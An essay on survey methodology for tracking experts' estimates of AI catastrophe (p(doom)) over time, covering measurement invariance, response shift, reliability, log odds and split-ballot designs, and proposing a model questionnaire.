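The answers for 2030 imply almost the same chance, 24%. This is only a rough check, since it leaves out moderate progress and medians don't have to add up in this way. But if the unconditional figure for 2050 rises to 3% in the next wave while the conditional figures stay at 1% and 5%, experts probably now expect faster progress. If the conditional figures rise instead, experts probably see AI as more dangerous than before at any given speed.

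That reasoning assumes that the scenarios mean the same thing in both waves, an assumption that will become harder to defend as 2030 approaches. In May 2026 METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, found that Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take human experts about three hours. The median LEAP expert had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. As AI improves, "slow progress by 2030" becomes harder to imagine. A panelist in 2028 might be able to imagine it only if a war or a government crackdown had stopped AI development, and might raise or lower her estimate for that reason.

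### No second measurement yet

Wave 10, in June and July 2026, was about the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers forecasts of life expectancy, economic growth and deaths from disease, and does not repeat the catastrophe questions. If FRI asks the catastrophe questions once a year, the next answers will come in about May or June 2027.

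The panel's measurements are a year apart, which makes it hard to tell why answers changed. Wave 9 closed three months before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made p(doom) widely discussed. If the experts' figures are higher in 2027, the increase could be due to his resignation, new AI systems or anything else that happened in between. If experts became more alarmed in September but their alarm faded by the following spring, the panel's data would not show it.

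The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard on which several AI models estimate the chance of catastrophe every week. These estimates are more frequent than the panel's, but they can't fill its gaps because they don't measure what the experts think. If FRI replaces an old model with a newer one, the change in the average will partly reflect the change of model.

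When it announced the dashboard, FRI contrasted the experts' 0.3% and 2% with Dario Amodei's 25%, which it misdescribed as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which could happen without the deaths of a tenth of humanity in five years. Even if FRI had described his figure correctly, the comparison would have shown little about how far he and the experts disagree.

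### What the panel holds fixed

The table applies the five parts of a complete p(doom) question to LEAP.

| Part | AI's impact (Waves 1 and 8) | AI catastrophe (Wave 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Six levels, open to interpretation | More than 10% of people die within five years |
| Cause | AI | AI, but open to interpretation |
| Deadline | End of 2040 | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Condition | None | Slow progress, rapid progress or none |
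| Format | Percentages that add up to 100% | Percentage |

The catastrophe questions are among the most precise in any survey of AI experts, but the outcome they define differs somewhat from doom. Like the tournament's version, it includes disasters from which civilization recovers and excludes a peaceful AI takeover. If panelists became convinced that AI would take control without killing many people, their answers would fall, although many of them might consider humanity's prospects just as bad.

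AI's role in these catastrophes is less clearly defined, because FRI describes them both as "directly caused by AI" and as "AI-related", which could cover very different events. Some panelists wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others thought that most of the other dangers would exist anyway. As more armies and laboratories use AI, panelists may start to count nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that they would previously have blamed on people. Someone could then raise her estimate for AI from 10% to 12% without thinking the world any more dangerous. FRI could detect this because it also asks about catastrophes from any cause, and her answer to that question would still be, say, 15%.

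LEAP can't yet show how much its answers depend on the percentage format or the exact wording. FRI has tested different default values and orders of options on the panel, and plans to experiment with the wording and order of questions. Murphy and colleagues promised to report the results of the completed tests later. A test like these on the catastrophe questions would help show how much the answers would have to change in 2027 to suggest that the experts had changed their minds.

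## When two waves measure the same belief

If the median LEAP expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 rises from 2% to 3% in 2027, FRI can conclude that the experts have become more worried only under measurement invariance. This means that an unchanged belief gets the same answer in both waves. Psychologists have studied this condition for decades, mostly to check whether tests are fair to different groups. Their methods also work for survey waves, but they suit attitudes and abilities better than probabilities.

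Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defines the condition like this:

*F*(*x* | *w*, *v*) = *F*(*x* | *w*)

*F* is the distribution of the answers *x*, *w* is what the questions are supposed to measure, and *v* is anything that sorts respondents into groups, such as age or sex. In a panel, *v* is the wave. Invariance means that once you know what someone believes, knowing whether she answered in 2026 or 2027 tells you nothing more about her answer. Answers can still change a lot between waves, as long as beliefs have changed too.

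Vandenberg and Lance, in *A Review and Synthesis of the Measurement Invariance Literature* (2000), call invariance a "logical prerequisite" for comparing groups and complain that researchers who study organizations rarely test for it.

### A straight line for each question

In practice, researchers test a simpler version, in which each answer is a straight-line function of the belief:

*y* = τ + λη + ε

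- *y* is a person's answer to one question in one wave.
- η (eta) is the belief or attitude that the questions have in common. Nobody can observe it directly.
- λ (lambda), the loading, is how much the answer rises when η rises by one.
- τ (tau), the intercept, is the answer to expect from someone whose η is zero.
- ε (epsilon) is random error, which averages zero.

Each question has its own τ and λ in each wave, and each person has their own η and ε. Suppose a question asks people to rate the danger of AI from 0 to 100, with τ = 10 and λ = 0.8. Someone with η = 50 will answer about 50. If τ is 15 in the next wave, the same person with the same belief will answer about 55.

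*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) describes four levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in every wave | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which belief | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings (λ) as well | How the belief varies with other things, such as age |
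| Scalar | The intercepts (τ) as well | Average beliefs |
| Strict | The variance of the errors (ε) as well | Average beliefs |

Researchers test whether two waves measure the same belief by fitting the model with everything free to vary, then forcing the loadings to be equal across waves, then the intercepts too. At each step, they check whether the model fits much worse.

Comparing averages requires the scalar level because the average answer contains the intercept. If the loadings are equal in both waves, the change in the average answer is:

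λ × (change in average belief) + (change in τ)

Metric invariance still allows a constant shift in answers between waves. A shift that adds five points to everybody's answer in one wave doesn't change the gap in worry between older and younger people, but it seriously distorts a comparison with last year's level of worry.

Meredith thought fairness required the strict level. If a test has larger errors for one group, equally able people from the two groups have different chances of getting the job. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that even strict invariance isn't enough for comparing individuals by their scores. Because an answer contains random error, the best guess about a person's belief lies somewhere between the answer and the group's average. Suppose 80% of the variance in answers reflects real differences in belief, and someone answers 40% in both waves, while the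 panel's average rises from 20% to 30%. An analyst who treats each wave separately should estimate:

Wave 1: 20 + 0.8 × (40 − 20) = 36%

Wave 2: 30 + 0.8 × (40 − 30) = 38%

The two points come entirely from the change in everyone else's answers. Sočan writes about groups rather than waves, and an analyst with panel data can do better by using both of a person's answers at once. Still, this effect is a good reason not to read much into one person's small change.

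### Why one question per wave isn't enough

For any number *c*:

τ + λη = (τ + *c*) + λ(η − *c*/λ)

If the intercept rises by *c* and everyone's belief falls by *c*/λ, every answer stays the same. An average p(doom) that rises from 10% to 15% could mean that people see more danger, that they see the same danger but now use higher numbers for it, or even that they see less danger but now use much higher numbers.

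The only ways out are to assume that τ hasn't moved or to bring in other information, such as answers to other questions.

### Three questions, one of which drifts

Suppose a panel rates three things from 0 to 100: how dangerous AI is, how worried they are about it, and how urgently governments should act. Between the two waves, several politicians propose banning superintelligence. Strong action now sounds more normal, so people who are just as concerned as before give higher ratings on the third question.

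| Question | τ in wave 1 | λ | Average in wave 1 | Average in wave 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 0 | 1 | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| Worry | 10 | 0.8 | 34 | 38 | +4 |
| Action | 5 | 1.2 | 41 | 53 | +12 |

The analyst sees only the answers and has to work out τ and λ. She begins by setting τ = 0 and λ = 1 for the danger question, which gives η the same scale as that question. The other loadings come from the covariances, which measure how far two answers rise and fall together from person to person. Say these are 320 for danger and worry, 480 for danger and action, and 384 for worry and action. Then:

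λ for worry = 384 / 480 = 0.8

λ for action = 384 / 320 = 1.2

With an average η of 30, the intercepts are 34 − 0.8 × 30 = 10 and 41 − 1.2 × 30 = 5.

Judging by the danger question, concern rose by 5 in wave 2. The score on the worry question should then have risen by 0.8 × 5 = 4, and it did. The score on the action question should have risen by 1.2 × 5 = 6 but rose by 12, so that question's intercept must have gone up by 6. The analyst can report that concern rose by 5, whereas averaging the three questions would have given a rise of 7.

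Researchers call this partial invariance. The usual advice is that two questions with stable loadings and intercepts are enough, although Leitgöb and colleagues cite simulations that support this advice and others that contradict it.

The same averages could also have another explanation. Concern may have risen by 10 and the action question stayed stable (1.2 × 10 = 12), while the danger and worry questions drifted down by 5 and 4. The analyst prefers the first explanation because it needs only one question to have drifted. That choice is sensible but could be wrong, so she should make it only if she has some independent reason to trust the danger question. If all three questions drift in proportion to their loadings, she can't distinguish the drift from a change in η.

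### Real change, a moved scale and a changed concept

In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three kinds of change in people's ratings of themselves and their workplaces. A person's p(doom) can also change in any of these three ways.

- Alpha change is real change on a scale that stays put. A researcher reads about AI agents breaking out of a test environment, decides that extinction is twice as likely as she thought, and goes from 5% to 10%.
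- Beta change is a change in how a person uses the scale. An economist who has never made forecasts writes "10%" for anything that would astonish him. After a year on a panel that scores his forecasts, he has learned that such things happen about 2% of the time. Extinction by AI would astonish him just as much as before, but he now writes "2%".
- Gamma change is a change in the concept. This is what happens when a respondent starts to count a comfortable life under friendly AIs as disempowerment and goes from 13% to 33%.

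The economist's second answer probably describes what he believed all along better than his first did, so beta change can be an improvement. But it would still make a panel look less worried than the year before, even if its members' beliefs hadn't changed. Some LEAP members may be learning in this way from their monthly forecasts.

*The measurement and control of beta change* gives the rule that a researcher can infer real change only after ruling out gamma and beta change.

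Health researchers have a similar scheme for response shift, which complicates before-and-after surveys like the one at Harvard. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* sets out the version by Sprangers and Schwartz. Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standards, much like beta change. Reconceptualization is a change in what the concept means to them, much like gamma change. Sprangers and Schwartz add reprioritization, in which the parts of the concept stay the same but their importance changes. For example, someone who rates how badly AI could turn out might once have thought mainly of extinction but now give more weight to losing political freedom.

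Frans Oort connected these processes to the levels of invariance. Reconceptualization breaks configural invariance, reprioritization changes the loadings, and recalibration usually changes the intercepts. This allows an analyst to split the change in a question's average into three parts. With Δ for "change in", and η̄ for the average belief in the wave shown:

change in average answer = Δτ + Δλ × η̄₂ + λ₁ × Δη̄

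Here Δτ is recalibration, Δλ × η̄₂ is reprioritization, and λ₁ × Δη̄ is true change. For the question about government action, these add up to 6 + 0 + 1.2 × 5 = 12. Even a small rise in its loading, from 1.2 to 1.3, would have added another 0.1 × 35 = 3.5 points.

Leitgöb and colleagues point out that the method works on averages, so it only detects shifts that many people make in the same direction. If half of a panel widens its definition of doom and the other half narrows it, the intercept might not change.

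Studies of patients suggest that people often change the standards they use when they answer. *Response shifting* describes research by Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues, who asked cancer patients what they had in mind when they answered. The patients had changed whom or what they compared themselves with in 152 of 342 pairs of answers (44%). At first, most compared themselves with how they had been before their diagnosis. A p(doom) respondent could similarly compare AI with nuclear war one year, and compare their own estimate with other people's the next.

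But changed standards don't always ruin the results. *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* applied Oort's approach to a general health questionnaire that cancer patients filled in before and after treatment. It detected recalibration in the question "Have you felt calm and peaceful?", which patients found easier to answer positively after treatment. Across the questionnaire, though, the estimates of true change were mostly close to the changes in the raw answers, and somewhat larger overall.

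### What three waves of one question can show

Many panel surveys can't include several questions about the same thing. Researchers can still estimate the reliability of a single question by asking it three times. Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from real differences between people rather than random error.

Two waves aren't enough to tell an unreliable question from changing beliefs, because the correlation between them is the question's reliability multiplied by the stability of people's beliefs. A correlation of 0.6 could come from a reliability of 0.8 and a stability of 0.75, or from a reliability of 0.6 and a stability of 1, with people's beliefs in exactly the same order both times. The two waves of LEAP answers about AI's impact have the same ambiguity.

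In 1969 Heise showed how a third wave helps. If *r*₁₂ is the correlation between waves 1 and 2, and so on, then:

reliability = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃

Random error weakens all three correlations between waves equally. Changes of mind accumulate, so they most weaken *r*₁₃, the correlation between the first and third waves. With *r*₁₂ = *r*₂₃ = 0.6 and *r*₁₃ = 0.45, reliability is *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃ = 0.36 / 0.45 = 0.8. In *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, Valera used this method on a knowledge test that 74 adults took once before and twice after family planning training.

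The formula assumes that the question is equally reliable in every wave, that errors in different waves are unrelated, and that beliefs in wave 3 depend on wave 1 only through wave 2. A temporary scare would violate the last assumption. If news alarms some panelists before wave 2 and they calm down by wave 3, their third answers will resemble their first more than the formula allows. If this raised *r*₁₃ from 0.45 to 0.55, the estimated reliability would fall to 0.65, and an analyst would mistake some of the alarm for random error. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that minor violations can cause a large bias, and that the estimates vary a lot from sample to sample when beliefs are unstable.

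An alternative in *Reliability for single item measures* is to repeat the question before anyone is likely to have changed their mind. With p(doom), people may remember the number they just gave, which would make the question look more reliable than it is.

Neither method detects drift. Correlations don't depend on averages, so if everybody's answer goes up by ten points because the question now means something else, the reliability estimate stays the same.

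### Different wordings or different claims

The model y = τ + λη + ε assumes that a single belief lies behind all the answers. That makes more sense for ratings of danger and worry than for p(doom) questions, because "extinction by 2050" and "extinction by 2100" are different claims, and people can change their minds about one and not the other.

Suppose a panel's average answers are:

| AI causes human extinction | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
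|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 5% | 10% |
| By 2100 | 20% | 20% |
| Ever | 25% | 25% |

The panelists may have understood every question and come to expect the danger sooner. An analyst who treats the three questions as measures of one belief will instead conclude that the belief hasn't changed and that the 2050 question has drifted, and so may dismiss the survey's most interesting result as measurement error.

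Methodologists describe this as the difference between reflective and formative measurement. Answers are reflective when the thing measured causes them, as a general fear of AI might cause high ratings on several questions. They are formative when they add up to the thing measured. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of alcohol consumption. A survey can add up the beer and wine people drink even if beer drinkers don't drink much wine. Likewise, the total risk of existential catastrophe is the risk of extinction plus the risk of disempowerment without extinction, and a person can raise their estimate of one while lowering their estimate of the other.

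Testa, Di Cuonzo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures* that Oort's method assumes reflective questions, and they propose another procedure for formative ones.

The single-belief model might still describe some respondents well. The ordinary forecasters who gave Assad nearly the same chance of falling within three months as within six were apparently reporting a general impression. If people answer p(doom) questions the same way, different questions measure one vague feeling of danger. The model would then fit careless respondents better than careful ones, and a survey that got people to think harder about each question would worsen the fit.

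### Checking whether answers are coherent

With probabilities, there is a check that doesn't require any hidden belief. If the cause is the same throughout, everyone's answers should satisfy:

P(extinction by 2050) ≤ P(extinction by 2100) ≤ P(extinction or disempowerment by 2100)

Someone who answers 10%, 8% and 15% has made a mistake or misread something, and a researcher can detect this from one person's answers in a single wave. The check also works on the medians of randomly assigned groups, and the medians for AI Impacts' control and general questions fail it.

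An equation is a stricter test than an inequality. A survey could ask for the chance of extinction, the chance of disempowerment without extinction, and the chance of either. The last answer should equal the sum of the other two. Here are three possible sets of answers from the same person:

| | Extinction | Disempowerment only | Either | Sum of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 5% | 8% | 13% | 13% |
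| Wave 2, version A | 5% | 8% | 20% | 13% |
| Wave 2, version B | 5% | 28% | 33% | 33% |

In version A, her answer to the combined question rose by seven points, though her answers to its parts did not change. One such case may be a mistake. If many panelists do it in the same direction, the combined question probably works differently than it did in wave 1. Researchers could not detect this by asking only a single question.

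Version B passes the test, but its answers could come from the respondent who now counts friendly AI rule as disempowerment. She applies her new definition to both questions, so her answers still add up. Coherence checks are therefore nearly useless for detecting gamma change, at least when a person changes the concept consistently.

Passing the inequalities means even less, because someone who gives 5% for 2050 and 20% for 2100 could be wrong by several points on either and still pass. The share of people who fail may be more informative. About 7% of respondents gave AI Impacts inconsistent timing forecasts in 2023. If that share rose to 21% in a later survey with the same questions, something about the questions or the respondents would have changed, and it would be unwise to compare the averages until the organizers knew what.

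### What log odds solve, and what they break

The straight-line model can also predict impossible probabilities, below 0% or above 100%. If λ is 1 and τ rises by ten points, it predicts that a person who used to say 95% will now say 105%.

Statisticians often deal with this by converting probabilities to log odds:

log odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the probability and ln is the natural logarithm. A 50% chance has log odds of zero, 10% has −2.2, and 90% has +2.2. Log odds have no upper or lower limit, so the line can't give a probability below 0% or above 100%.

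They also treat the effect of evidence more sensibly. Suppose three people hear a piece of news that is twice as likely in a world heading for doom as in one that isn't. By Bayes' theorem, which describes how evidence should change a probability, each person's odds should double:

| Before | After | Change in points | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | +1.0 | +0.69 |
| 20% | 33.3% | +13.3 | +0.69 |
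| 50% | 66.7% | +16.7 | +0.69 |

The first person seems to have ignored the news if the change is measured in percentage points, but all three reacted equally in log odds. Log odds are therefore a natural scale for a panel in which some people start at 1% and others at 50%.

The log odds of 0% are minus infinity and those of 100% are plus infinity, so a single answer of 0% makes the group's average log odds infinite. Many people answer 0% in p(doom) surveys. An analyst can leave them out, but then the survey loses its firmest skeptics. She can also replace 0% with a small number, but then the result depends on which number she picks.

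Suppose nine people answer 10% in both waves and a tenth person goes from 0% to 1%. If the analyst replaces 0% with 0.5%, the average log odds rise by 0.07, about as much as if everyone had gone from 10% to 10.6%. If she replaces it with one in a million, they rise by 0.92, as if everyone had gone from 10% to 22%. The data don't favor either choice, because someone who writes 0% may mean "less than half a percent" or "impossible".

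Very small probabilities are a problem for log odds even when nobody answers zero. Going from 0.01% to 0.1% is as big a change in log odds as going from 10% to 53%. That is right for a superforecaster who has thought carefully about whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. For most people the difference is probably noise, but log odds can make it the largest change in the survey. It seems best to calculate changes in both log odds and percentage points, and to distrust any conclusion that appears in only one of them. Log odds also don't make a forecast of extinction by 2050 comparable with one of extinction by 2100.

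### Does a failed test make comparison impossible?

Methodologists have argued for years about what to do when a survey asks several suitable questions but fails the test for scalar invariance. Leitgöb and colleagues say that meaningful comparisons of averages require invariance to hold at least approximately or for some of the questions. They admit that surveys of many countries rarely achieve full invariance.

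Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, think this problem is overstated. They argue that measures often fail the test because their scales have fixed ends. When two groups have very different averages, the answers of the group near one end get squeezed together, which changes how the questions correlate even if both groups understand them the same way. They also find that an index of values can fail the test and still relate to other variables as theory predicts, and they regard those relationships as better evidence that the index works.

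The squeezing could easily happen with p(doom). If most of a panel answers between 0% and 5% in one wave and between 10% and 60% in a later one, the loadings may well change even though everyone reads the questions the same way as before.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply that statistical models for ordered categories can handle answers near the ends of a scale. They also object that checking an index against other variables already assumes it is comparable between groups, and that Welzel and colleagues never properly justify treating their values index as formative. Fischer, Karl and colleagues are more conciliatory in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* (2023). They agree that researchers shouldn't rely narrowly on a single tool, but as their title suggests, an index can predict other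 things well and still be biased. In *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert stand by their claim and offer a mathematical proof that differences in averages on closed scales produce non-invariance.

Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) show in *Does strict invariance matter?* that, for data in ordered categories, the usual rule that scalar invariance is enough to compare both average beliefs and average answers is only partly true. This would matter for surveys that offer ranges as answers, like the one at Harvard.

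To find out how much difference the tests make in practice, Bratt compared simple averages of answers to trust questions in the European Social Survey with scores from a model that corrects for non-invariance. The data covered 546,954 respondents in 39 countries and 11 rounds. Between countries in the same round, the two measures correlated at 0.98 or higher, so the corrections hardly mattered. Over time within a country, they usually agreed closely too, but for political trust in Belgium the correlation was only 0.79. That exception matters to anyone tracking opinion over time, because they can't know in advance whether their panel will show a similar discrepancy.

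A failed test is a reason to find out which question caused the failure and whether the conclusion holds without it, but the critics seem right that it doesn't make the data worthless. Bratt found fairly stable measurement over time within most countries, which is somewhat reassuring for panels. Waves of a panel in one language avoid the problems of translation and culture that much of the dispute is about.

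More worryingly, the invariance test in Bratt's paper missed the effect of a change in survey method. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the survey's tenth round replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries and recovered in the next round, probably because people claim to be more trusting when they talk to an interviewer. So the answers weren't comparable with those from other countries. Yet the share of loadings and intercepts that the test flagged fell in that round, from 7.6% to 6.9% for social trust and from 27.1% to 18.3% for political trust.

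The likely explanation is the one-question problem on a larger scale. If answering without an interviewer lowers the answers to all the trust questions together, the result looks like a fall in trust. A p(doom) panel could go wrong in the same way if high numbers became fashionable among AI researchers and raised every answer at once. Bratt could recognize the problem because 22 countries had kept using interviewers and showed no such drop.

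## Designing a panel that can detect a change of mind

The organizers of a p(doom) panel can plan a comparison like Bratt's in advance. Whenever they introduce a new question, they can pick some panelists at random to keep answering the old one.

Without such a comparison, researchers can spend years explaining a change that may not have happened. In the 1970s, several political scientists found that Americans' opinions had suddenly become more consistent. The average correlation between people's views on different domestic issues, such as school funding and jobs, rose from 0.23 in 1958 to 0.54 in 1964. The researchers looked for the cause in rising education, interest in politics and the upheavals of the 1960s. But the survey's organizers had reworded the questions between 1960 and 1964. *Ideological Constraint in the Mass Public* attributes the reported change to the new questions, and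 Eric Smith (1989), in *The Unchanging American Voter*, argues that nobody can use the answers to measure change over those four years.

### A model questionnaire

The sample questions below are for a panel that starts in early 2027. From item 2 onwards, every page shows the same definitions:

- Extinction: no human being is alive.
- Permanent disempowerment: people are alive, but humanity can no longer set its own main goals, overrule AI systems or change the rules they work under, and has no realistic way to regain that ability. Count this even if people live well. Don't count rule by a human dictator who controls the AI.
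- Caused by AI: it would probably not have happened without AI more capable than the systems on sale on January 1, 2027. Count misuse by people as well as AI that escapes their control.
- AGI: AI that can do every work task, including physical ones, at least as well and as cheaply as human experts, whether or not employers use it.

| Item | Sample wording | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
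| 1. Bridge question | AI Impacts' general question, word for word | Taking the effect of an edit for a change of mind |
| 2. Extinction | "What is the probability that AI causes human extinction before 2035? Before 2050? Before 2100?" | Mixing outcomes, and ignoring the length of the period |
| 3. Disempowerment | "What is the probability that at the start of 2035, people are alive but permanently disempowered because of AI? 2050? 2100?" | Private definitions of doom that shift between waves |
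| 4. Either outcome | "What is the probability that AI causes either of these before 2100?" | Misreading, because the answer should equal the sum of items 2 and 3 |
| 5. Rolling window | "What is the probability that AI causes human extinction within ten years from today?" | Losing sight of near-term fears as the 2035 deadline approaches |
| 6. AGI timing | "What is the probability that AGI exists before 2035? Before 2050? Before 2100?" | Taking earlier dates for greater danger |
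| 7. Risk with AGI | "Suppose AGI exists before 2050. What is the probability that AI causes human extinction before 2050?" | Conditions that people assume without saying so |
| 8. Risk without AGI | "Suppose AGI does not exist before 2050. What is the probability that AI causes human extinction before 2050?" | Leaving out the danger from weaker AI |

The definition of disempowerment adapts one in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which requires that the survivors lose practical influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. The two instructions after it settle cases that people in the field disagree about. Organizers who consider a permanent dictatorship a form of doom could count it instead. For measuring change, which option they choose matters less than specifying it for the panelists, who might otherwise decide differently each year.

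The definition of the cause names a date because "today's AI" would refer to more powerful systems in each new wave. AGI has a demanding definition because items 6 to 8 would stop being informative if AI passed that milestone in 2028.

Answers to item 3 can fall as the date gets later without being inconsistent, since people who have lost control by 2050 may be dead by 2100. The chance of AGI by 2050 in item 6 and the risks in items 7 and 8 should together imply the answer to item 2 for 2050. The software should record any mismatch without telling the panelist. Otherwise panelists would learn to make their answers fit, and the second wave would differ from the first even if nobody had changed their mind.

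Panelists type each answer as a percentage into an empty box, with no slider, default value or list of rare events. The instructions allow decimals such as 0.01. That example could lead some panelists to give lower answers, so it also has to stay the same in every round.

Panels with room for more conditions, such as an international treaty on AI, could choose them with the method in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Experts built simple networks of forecasting questions, chosen for how much the answers would reveal about the larger question.

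### Where the bridge question goes

AI Impacts' general question is a flawed measure of p(doom) because it merges two outcomes and has no deadline. But these flaws are the same in every wave, and AI Impacts has published answers from 2022 and 2023 for comparison.

The repeated question comes first in the questionnaire, before the definitions, because context can change people's answers even when the wording stays the same. In 1986, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests American schoolchildren, seemed to find a large drop in reading ability since 1984. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that the drop was among 9- and 17-year-olds, while 13-year-olds had improved slightly. A second investigation, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), concluded that the assessors had probably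 caused most of the drop by asking the 1984 questions in a different context. It advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure" (quoted in Rothman, 1990, *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*).

New items should go at the end of the questionnaire, where adding or editing them can't affect answers people have already given. The 1990 report also recommended using new test questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two assessments in a row.

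A bridge question can still stop measuring the same thing if its words change meaning. The US Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, asked about workers "on layoff". Most people once understood a layoff as temporary, with the worker returning when business improved. By the late 1980s, most used the word for permanent job loss, as Polivka and Miller (1998) explain in *The CPS after the Redesign*. The meaning of "disempowerment" could change too, which would give the organizers good reason to edit the question.

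### How to change a question

The safe way to change a question is to give a random half of the panel the old wording and the other half the new wording in the same wave. A separate trial beforehand is a poor substitute.

Before introducing a new Current Population Survey questionnaire in January 1994, the government tried it for 18 months on a separate sample of 12,000 households. The results suggested that the new questions would raise the unemployment rate by half a percentage point. The two samples then swapped questionnaires. If the new questions raised the rate, the smaller sample's rate should now have been below the main survey's, but it was still higher. Polivka and Miller estimate that the new questions added only 0.08 points, which could be due to chance, and that something about the smaller sample added 0.41. Its interviewers had fewer households to visit, so they may have tried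 harder to reach people who didn't respond at first. In a p(doom) panel, both halves should therefore get the same invitation, payment and dates.

Since 1984, the General Social Survey has used a split ballot to ask Americans about 11 areas of government spending. Half of the respondents hear the original names of the areas, and half hear different ones. Tom Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, found that the share who thought the government spent too little was 43.7 points lower for "welfare" than for "assistance to the poor". For eight of the 11 areas, the size of the wording effect did not change significantly in 20 years. But "halting the rising crime rate" was 16.7 points more popular than "law enforcement" in 1987 and only 4.6 points more popular in 2004. Crime had fallen in the 1990s, and people may have noticed that it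 was no longer rising. Wording effects may therefore change over time, so a panel's organizers should repeat the split ballot every few waves.

Splitting a sample between two questionnaires makes the results from each less precise, since halving a sample makes standard errors about 40% larger. In 2024 the US government gave about half of the households in its survey of crime victims a redesigned questionnaire and the other half the old one, to find out whether it would need to adjust the historical trend (Bureau of Justice Statistics, *NCVS Redesign 2025 Supporting Statement A*, 2024). The Bureau based its main 2024 figures on the old questionnaire alone. In those figures, the share of violent crimes that victims had reported to the police jumped from around half to over 60%. The most likely reason is the smaller sample, according to *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*.

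### From 12% to 18% without a change of mind

Suppose a panel of 600 people gives an average answer of 12% in its first wave, and the organizers then improve the wording. If they gave everyone the new version in wave 2 and the average was 18%, they would probably report that concern had risen by half, even though the new wording could explain the increase.

With a split ballot, 300 randomly chosen people get the new wording and average 18%, while the 300 who keep the old wording still average 12%. Both groups lived through the same year, so the six-point difference comes from the wording, and the best estimate of the change in belief is zero.

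In wave 3 everyone gets the new wording, and the people who already had it in wave 2 now average 20%. The change since the first wave is then:

(12 − 12) + (20 − 18) = 2 points

The zero change comes from people who answered the old wording in waves 1 and 2, and the two-point change comes from people who answered the new wording in waves 2 and 3. Each figure is based on the same people's answers to a single wording.

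The link adds uncertainty, though. If answers have a standard deviation (SD) of 23 points in each wave and a person's answers in two waves correlate at 0.8, the SD of individual changes is 23 × √(2 × 0.2) ≈ 14.5 points. With 300 people, each of the two steps has a standard error of 14.5 / √300 ≈ 0.84 points, and their sum has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The 95% interval for the total change runs from −0.3 to 4.3 points. If all 600 people had kept the old wording throughout, the standard error of the total change would have been half as large.

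The link also assumes that a change in belief moves answers to both wordings by the same number of points. The new wording might instead multiply answers by 1.5, so that a rise from 12% to 14% on the old wording would be a rise from 18% to 21% on the new one. Polivka and Miller calculated both kinds of correction for unemployment and recommended the multiplying kind for comparisons over long periods. Neither kind is safe to apply to an individual's p(doom). For example, adding six points to the answer of someone who said 0% would record a concern she may not have.

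### What a few hundred people can show

The gap between AI Impacts' general and control questions in 2023 was 3.2 points, and answers to the general question had an SD of 23. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 5% significance level, a split ballot needs:

people per wording = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 23² / 3.2² ≈ 810

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. The total is 1,620 people. AI Impacts could survey that many people, but it is almost five times the 339 experts who answered the early LEAP surveys.

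If each person answers both wordings, differences between people cancel out. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two answers:

people in total = 2 × (1 − 0.8) × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 23² / 3.2² ≈ 160

Someone who has just typed 10% may remember that answer and repeat it on a similar question to be consistent, which hides the effect of the wording. As a check, the organizers can randomize the order and compare only the first answers, but with 80 people per wording, that comparison would probably miss any difference smaller than about ten percentage points.

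A better option for a panel is to show each person one wording and adjust for their answer in the previous wave. If answers in the two waves correlate at 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance, so the split ballot needs about 290 people per wording instead of 810.

The table shows the smallest average effect or change that a panel of 300 has an 80% chance of detecting, under the same assumptions.

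| Comparison | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| Split ballot, 150 people per wording | 7.4 points |
| Split ballot, adjusted for the previous wave | 4.5 points |
| Everyone answers both wordings | 2.4 points, if memory doesn't interfere |
| Change between waves, same wording | 2.4 points |

A panel of 300 can detect a fairly small change of mind if the question's wording stays the same. If the wording changes, the panel can't reliably detect a wording effect of that size. With only 59 people, as in the 2026 Summit survey, a split ballot would be nearly useless because the wording effect would have to be about 17 points to be detected.

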